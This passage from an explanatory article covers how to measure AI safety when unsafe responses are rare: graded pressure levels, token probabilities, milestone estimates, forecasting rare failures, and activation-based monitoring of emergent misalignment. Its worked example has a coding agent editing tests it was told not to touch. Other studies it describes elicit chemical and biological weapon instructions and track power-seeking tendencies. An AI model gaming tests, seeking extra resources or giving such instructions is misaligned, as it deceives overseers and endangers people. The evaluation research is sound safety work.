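That rewrite makes the harm more obvious and the language simpler, as most of DeStefano and Johnson's rewrites did. The two changes are worth testing separately. If simpler language alone raises the safe rate, the model probably failed to understand the original request. Each plain request also needs a harmless counterpart with similar words, such as a request for an email that warns people about bank fraud, because a model could refuse anything containing "bank passwords" without having learned much about harm.

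If a model instead almost never acts unsafely, the items have to make unsafe behaviour more likely, and how to do this depends on why it is rare. In the three-step example, the weak and strong models both had an unsafe rate of 2%. The weak one already attempted most of the requests it understood but nearly always failed. Even if pressure made it attempt all of them, its unsafe rate would rise only to 2.5%. Making the act easier, for instance by giving the model a tool that does the harm in one step, could raise its success rate to 80% and its unsafe rate to 32%.

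The strong model could carry out most requests but declined nearly all of them, so a better tool would make little difference to its unsafe rate. If pressure raised the share of requests it attempted from 2.5% to 40%, its unsafe rate would rise to 32%.

### A design with five levels of pressure

Suppose a coding agent must repair a program so that it passes a set of tests, and is clearly told not to edit the tests. Editing them is the unsafe act. The tests are equally easy to edit at every level, and each level adds one source of pressure to those before it.

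The levels in the table have difficulties of 0 to 4, all with a discrimination of 1. The agent starts at θ = 4. A helpful intervention raises θ by 1 and a harmful one lowers it by 1. The last two columns show how many independent responses per arm a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting each effect.

| Level and added pressure | Unsafe rate before | After helpful | After harmful | Responses to detect benefit | Responses to detect harm |
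|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: none | 1.8% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 1,500 | 570 |
| 2: the honest repair is long | 4.7% | 1.8% | 11.9% | 570 | 230 |
| 3: the deadline is in an hour | 11.9% | 4.7% | 26.9% | 230 | 110 |
| 4: failure will end the project | 26.9% | 11.9% | 50.0% | 110 | 70 |
| 5: nobody will check the tests | 50.0% | 26.9% | 73.1% | 70 | 70 |

At level 1, detecting the benefit takes more than two and a half times as many responses as detecting the harm. At level 5, the two are equally easy to detect, and detecting the benefit takes less than a twentieth as many responses as at level 1.

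Real levels won't be spaced this evenly, and nobody can know in advance how a given model will respond to them. That calls for a pilot:

1. Write at least 50 different scenarios, each in five versions.
2. Run the untreated model once on every version.
3. Keep the levels at which the unsafe rate is between roughly 20% and 80%. If there are none, add a stronger or weaker level and try again.
4. Discard the pilot results and measure the baseline afresh in the main study, so that regression to the mean doesn't look like an effect.

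The limits of 20% and 80% are a rule of thumb. At an unsafe rate of 20%, an item still provides 64% of its maximum information, compared with 36% at a rate of 10% and 7% at 1.8%. A pilot of this size is imprecise (13 unsafe responses out of 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 16% to 40%), but information changes slowly in the middle of the scale, so a rough placement is enough. School tests have a similar rule. SCOPE found that when average pupils can answer at least half the questions, usually no more than about 10% of pupils score at the floor.

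Running two neighbouring difficulty levels in the main study is sensible because a strong intervention could cut a 27% baseline to 2%. The harder level would then still show how much further the model can improve.

Models that differ widely need different levels. Levels 4 and 5 are suitable for the agent at θ = 4. An agent at θ = 1 would have unsafe rates of 27%, 50% and 73% at levels 1 to 3, and 88% or more above that, so the two agents have no suitable level in common. A third agent at θ = 2.5 would have unsafe rates of 38% at level 3 and 62% at level 4. It can link the other two because it shares level 3 with the agent at θ = 1 and level 4 with the agent at θ = 4.

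### Does pressure measure the same trait?

The main objection to this design is that behaviour under strong pressure may depend on a different trait from behaviour in ordinary use. An agent that edits the tests at level 5 may be deferring to a user who seems to want the edit. At level 1, the same act would more likely reflect carelessness about instructions. An intervention that reduces deference could then appear to succeed at level 5 without improving behaviour in ordinary use.

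The objection is serious, and the school tests show that it holds in some cases but not in others. DeStefano and Johnson's easier questions fitted the old scale, while the letter task in Lango did not function like an easier reading test. The objection may also apply to safety benchmarks. Stewart and colleagues predicted responses to HarmBench better when they gave direct requests and requests embedded in a longer context separate values of θ, so changing the form of a request may change what it measures.

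Whether the levels share one trait is something researchers can test. If they do, three predictions follow:

- Models come in the same order at every level, apart from noise. If agent A is unsafe less often than agent B at level 3 but clearly more often at level 5, a single θ can't describe both. (The order of the *levels* may differ between models if the items differ in discrimination.)
- Results at some levels predict results at others. Levels 4 and 5 put the example agent at θ = 4, which implies an unsafe rate of 4.7% at level 2. In 1,000 independent responses there, about 34 to 60 should be unsafe. A count of 10 or 120 would mean that the scale doesn't hold.
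- An intervention changes θ by the same amount at each level. If training on stories about deadlines helps only at levels 3 to 5, it has taught the model something about deadlines.

Testing the first prediction requires a varied set of models, since the order of only two or three could match by chance. The third prediction matters most for judging an intervention, because an intervention can work at some levels and fail at others without changing the models' order.

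All three are hardest to check at level 1, the level closest to ordinary use, because unsafe responses are rare there. Good agreement from level 2 upwards makes agreement at level 1 a reasonable expectation but doesn't prove it. If an effect is large at level 5 and shrinks in θ at each step down, it is safest to assume that little of it remains in ordinary use.

### Detecting a change and estimating a rate

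The researchers chose level 5 because it gives an unsafe rate near 50%, so that rate does not estimate how often the agent will edit tests for real users, even if all the levels measure one trait. With a safer agent, they would have added pressure until the rate was again about 50%.

The unsafe rate in deployment also depends on how often each situation occurs. Suppose 90% of real tasks resemble level 1, 8% level 2, 1.9% level 3, 0.09% level 4 and 0.01% level 5. The average of the agent's unsafe rates at each level, weighted by these shares, is about 2.3%. Levels 4 and 5, which are best for detecting a change, contribute only 0.03 percentage points of this, while level 1 contributes 1.6.

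Extrapolating from the higher levels to level 1 is risky, because a study of ordinary size couldn't distinguish the logistic curve from the bell curve at levels 3 to 5. At level 1, the logistic curve gives 1.8% and the bell curve gives 0.9%, so the estimated rate in deployment would be 2.3% or 1.4%, respectively.

A few hundred responses under pressure can establish whether an intervention made the agent safer. Estimating how often the agent will be unsafe for real users takes a separate test, with a large sample of tasks like theirs and usually thousands of responses.

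## Measures finer than a yes-or-no score

Evaluators can move a score off the floor by changing the test items. They can also keep the items and record more about each response than whether it was safe. A model that refuses all 400 requests in a test may be far from complying with any of them or close to complying with many, but the count of unsafe responses is zero in both cases.

### The probability of an unsafe answer

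For each token of an answer, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software picks one. Evaluators with access to these probabilities can feed the model a prompt followed by a particular answer and multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The product is the chance that the model would give exactly that answer, and it can be measured even if it is one in a million.

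Suppose a test has 400 multiple-choice questions with one unsafe option each, and an intervention raises the probability of the unsafe option from 0.01% to 0.1% on every question. If the software always picks the most likely option, the unsafe rate is zero before and after the intervention. If it samples from the probabilities instead, the expected number of unsafe answers rises from 0.04 to 0.4, but there is still about a 64% chance of seeing no unsafe answers in either run. Detecting the tenfold increase by counting answers would take more than 10,000 responses in each condition.

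In log-odds, however, the increase is 2.3 units. Even if the standard deviation of the shift across questions were 1.5 units, ten questions would be enough to estimate the average shift with a standard error of about 0.5.

The main weakness is that this measures the probability of only one exact answer. That is fine for multiple-choice questions, but in free text the same harmful instructions can be worded in thousands of ways. The probability of one wording can rise because the model has learned a particular phrasing, while its overall chance of giving harmful instructions stays the same.

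### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known argument about coarse and fine measures concerned capabilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from smaller models. This worried safety researchers because a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning.

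In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that sudden jumps in measured ability as models get larger come mostly from how answers are scored. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only if all L tokens are right, the chance of a correct answer is roughly p^L. The table shows this for five-token answers.

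| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a fully correct answer | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3.1% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 16.8% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59.0% | 0.5 |

The first column rises and the last column falls in equal steps, but the middle column stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a 200-question test, the model in the first row would get every question wrong about 61% of the time and seem to have no ability.

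Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on models of the GPT-3 family, which had seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly. When they counted wrong tokens in the same answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but used more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of a list of claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, had appeared under two scoring rules that give full credit or none.

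Later work found jumps that finer scoring doesn't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models during training and measured the probability they gave to the correct answer on two exam benchmarks. This probability began to rise only after the models' general error in predicting text fell below a certain level; until then, it stayed flat. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in the random seed of their training. On an addition task, their results formed two clusters even on a continuous measure of error.

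A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported cases but not all. In a safety test, a small model's score of zero may therefore hide a steady rise that a finer measure would detect, but a flat line on the finer measure doesn't rule out a later jump.

### Likelihood as a guide in small models

If the probability of an answer changes before the score does, that probability should help researchers predict from small models how large ones will behave. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this for capabilities in *DataDecide*. They trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. For every pair of datasets, they tested whether they could use the small models to predict which dataset would produce the better billion-parameter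 model, a choice that guessing would get right half the time.

On two coding tests, the small models almost never produced a working program, so comparing their scores was little better than guessing which training dataset was best. Comparing the probabilities the models gave to correct programs raised the accuracy of these predictions to about 80%. Across the benchmarks that Magnusson and colleagues tested, a measure predicted well when the differences between datasets were larger than the noise between training runs. Using probabilities often increased those differences or reduced the noise.

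On two mathematics benchmarks, however, the small models' probabilities predicted the large models' scores no better than the small models' own scores did. More than 80% of the time, they did correctly predict which large model would give correct answers a higher probability. On the tasks where probabilities had helped, ordinary accuracy tended to predict better once the small models had used about a tenth of the large models' computing power.

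One measure that worked well at small scale added up the probabilities of both the correct and incorrect answers. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it may show how familiar a model is with a subject. Familiarity could be misleading in a safety test, because a model trained on a lot of chemistry may assign a higher probability to a text about toxic gases without being more willing to help someone make them.

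### Partial credit

Evaluators who can't see a model's probabilities can still grade its responses on a scale. Suppose a judge scores 100 responses from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful), and anything above 0.5 counts as unsafe. Before an intervention, every response scores 0. Afterwards, 20 responses contain vague hints and score 0.2, while the other 80 still score 0. The unsafe rate is 0% both times, but the average score has risen to 0.04.

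Four fully harmful responses and 96 harmless ones would also average 0.04, which would be a far more serious result. A graded average is therefore hard to interpret without the number of responses at each grade.

Grading responses on a scale also adds little if nearly all of them belong at one end. Kaplan (2026) found this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, after training two open models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Kaplan then asked the models unrelated questions about whether they would take more resources or access than a task required. One judge labeled each reply as aligned or not, and another graded it from 1 to 7.

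One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning on and only correct advice in its training data, 97% of its replies got a 7, the highest grade, so the seven-point scale had the same ceiling as the yes-or-no label. When three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the average grade fell by only 0.02 and the safe rate by 1.2 percentage points. Neither drop was significant.

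### Milestones and expert help

Tasks with several steps can also give partial credit for the steps an agent completes. In its 2024 evaluations of dangerous capabilities, Google DeepMind used partial success to estimate the chance of complete success. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) describe and test two of DeepMind's estimation methods in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*.

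The milestone method divides a task into steps that the agent must complete in order. Evaluators start the agent at the beginning of each step, as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and measure how often it completes that step. They then multiply these rates to estimate the agent's chance of completing the whole task.

An agent that completes each of three steps 10% of the time has a 0.1% chance of completing all three. If evaluators ran the whole task 300 times, there would be about a 74% chance of seeing no successes. If they instead ran each step 100 times, they would expect about ten successes per step. Multiplying the three success rates would then give an estimate for the whole task with a standard error of about half its value, which is imprecise but much more informative than seeing no successes.

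If the agent can't get through the milestones either, an expert can help. In the expert best-of-N method, the model proposes several continuations at each point, ranked by the probability it assigns them, and the expert picks the first one that would make progress. Picking the continuation at rank i multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i+1)), which is 1/2 for the first, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The factor shrinks with rank because a lower-ranked choice means the expert contributed more.

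Højmark and colleagues compared both methods with actual success rates on ten tasks, such as logic and mathematics problems that required running code. The agents used GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo, and most estimates came from 100 runs per task and 100 per milestone. When a run counted as a success only if the agent gave the right answer at every milestone, the actual rate was outside the milestone method's 97.5% confidence interval on only one task. When only the final answer counted, as it usually does in real use, the actual rate was outside the interval on seven of the ten tasks. The method consistently underestimated the rate because agents had reached the right answer by routes that the milestones left out.

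The expert method did worse. Its estimates were too low on every task and had little relation to the actual rates. Its formula explains much of this. A model whose first choice is always right would succeed every time, but the formula gives it a 1/2⁵ chance, or about 3%, of completing five steps.

For a dangerous task, an underestimate is more harmful than an overestimate because it makes a model look safer than it is. The tasks had to be easy enough for the agents to complete sometimes, since otherwise there would have been nothing to compare the estimates with. We therefore don't know how large the bias is on tasks that agents never complete.

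In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out what evaluators can conclude if an agent fails every attempt at every milestone. If it fails ten attempts at each of four milestones, their assumptions imply with 97.5% confidence that its chance of passing all four in a row is below about 1 in 16,600. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would only put that chance below about 9%.

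Real attackers can keep trying, however, and their chance of success then depends on how much progress they lose with each failure. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of finishing stays below 1% for at least 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If it keeps the milestones it has passed, the limit is 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the task has no other route, an assumption that failed for the milestone method in the test by Højmark and colleagues.

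### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A model that never fails on 1,000 prompts may still fail when millions of people use it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this risk from the prompts that come closest to causing a failure. Its basic measure is the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. This probability varies widely between prompts, and much of the risk often comes from the few where it is highest.

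They proceed in four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer prompts, such as the worst one in 100,000.

On such a line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01% and the worst in 1,000 has one of 0.1%. Then −ln p has fallen from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast continues like this:

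| Number of prompts | −ln p for the worst prompt | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts that asked Claude models how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the ten highest scores.

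For most of these tests, the elicitation probability was the chance that the model would produce one specific harmful text. This is easy to compute, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it may not reflect how often the model gives useful instructions. They therefore ran a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or 500 responses per prompt and counting those with a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any prompt would work more than half the time.

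The forecast depends on ten prompts, so another sample of prompts can give a noticeably different result. It also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test, but attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail. The method is better suited to warning of rare failures than to comparing a model before and after an intervention. If forecasts are often off by a factor of ten, they can't show that an intervention has halved the risk.

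### Reading internal activations

The finest measures use a model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. Researchers can compare the activations of two versions of a model on the same prompts, even if both versions give the same answers.

A small study from April 2026 used this to look for early signs of harmful training. It trained Llama 3.2-3B and Llama 3.1-8B on medical advice, with bad advice making up 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the examples. It then measured how far the activations in one layer had turned away from those of a model trained only on good advice. With 5% bad advice, this drift was already 28% of its level with 100% bad advice, and with 10% it was 45%.

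Language-model judges that read the models' answers detected almost no difference until the dose was 100%. With more revealing questions, found by an automated search, they detected a difference at 50% but not below. So part of the gap came from the first set of questions, and better questions might narrow it further.

The author describes the results as exploratory. They cover two models from one family and one kind of bad advice, and the computing budget was small. The measure also has its own floor, because a distance can't be negative. Two models trained on the same good advice with different random seeds would also show some drift, and it is unclear how much of the 28% is this kind of noise.

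Kaplan's study suggests caution about finer measures. It measured movement along directions in Qwen's activations, each associated with a trait such as seeking power, so the readings could rise or fall. At a 7.5% dose of harmful advice, the power-seeking reading had moved −1% of its full shift and the honesty reading 0%. Only the harmlessness reading, which was noisier, had moved noticeably, by 23%.

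### Does a finer measure still measure behaviour?

A common objection to all these methods is that they may detect changes that are irrelevant to safety. Safety evaluations matter because of what models do, and an intervention that changes a model's activations, or makes an unsafe answer ten times as likely but still extremely rare, may never harm anyone.

The objection is right about many measures. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They trained four models on dangerous answers to questions about extreme sports, and trained copies of them on harmless answers to the same questions. The dangerous versions gave misaligned responses to unrelated questions up to 26% of the time, and the harmless versions less than 0.5% of the time. Yet in Llama, the harmless version's activations drifted 72% as far as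 the dangerous version's, so someone who saw only the size of the drift could easily have raised a false alarm.

Nghiem and colleagues did much better by measuring how the models had moved along seven trait directions. On three datasets they had not used to set it up, the method missed 1.8% of the dangerous versions and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. But it rarely gave advance warning. Of 24 training runs that made a model dangerous, it flagged four before the dangerous behaviour appeared, 16 at the same time, and four afterwards.

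Kaplan found a case where the objection would have been misleading. The table shows the internal reading for power-seeking and how much Qwen's safe rate on questions about taking extra resources fell compared with a version trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training data | Internal reading, % of full shift | Fall in safe rate, reasoning off | Fall in safe rate, reasoning on |
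|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 4.7 points | 0.0 points |
| 50% | 49% | 15.0 points | 0.9 points |
| 75% | 71% | 30.4 points | 1.2 points |
| 90% | 94% | 36.1 points | 8.7 points |
| 100% | 100% | 42.9 points | 12.1 points |

With reasoning on, the internal reading seems to be only weakly related to behaviour until the harmful share reaches 90%. But the same models became steadily less safe with reasoning off. Companies often shorten or turn off reasoning to save money, so the change seen in the activations could affect users.

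A ceiling explains some of the difference between the last two columns. When the model was trained only on correct advice, its safe rate was 96.6% with reasoning on and 87.8% with it off. The fall of 30.4 points with reasoning off is about 1.7 units of log-odds. The same shift from 96.6% would be a fall of about 12 points, which the test would have detected easily. The actual fall was 1.2 points, so reasoning also reduced the effect of the altered weights on the model's behavior. Kaplan found that even 256 tokens of reasoning removed most of the fall at the 75% dose.

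Before relying on a finer measure, researchers can run three checks:

- *Dose and response.* A stronger version of an intervention should move the measure further. The total amount of training has to stay the same, as it did in Kaplan's study, because otherwise a measure of how much the model has changed in general would pass this check too.
- *Agreement with behaviour.* The measure and the unsafe rate should move together wherever both can register a change. If ordinary use is too close to the floor, researchers can compare them on harder items, at higher doses or with reasoning off.
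- *A control with no expected effect.* The measure should stay about the same after harmless training of the same kind and length. If it doesn't, the harmless version has to serve as the baseline.

Kaplan's internal readings pass the first two checks but fail the third. Training on correct advice moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful advice then moved it, although the model's answers to the questions about extra resources became no less safe. If measured against the untrained model, roughly two-thirds of the reading after harmful training would therefore reflect training in general. Two models trained on the same data with different seeds also differed by 16% of the full shift, so the 20% reading at the lowest dose in the table is barely distinguishable from random variation.

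The control also needs a behavioural test. In Kaplan's study, training on correct advice looked harmless, but it lowered Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests by 31 percentage points with reasoning off, a large effect on a different kind of safety. If a finer measure had moved after that training, it might have reflected a real change.

Agreement also has to hold for the kind of intervention under study. One version of Nghiem and colleagues' method missed every dangerous case when they applied it without adjustment to a larger Qwen model. Recalibrating it on that model reduced the miss rate to 16%.
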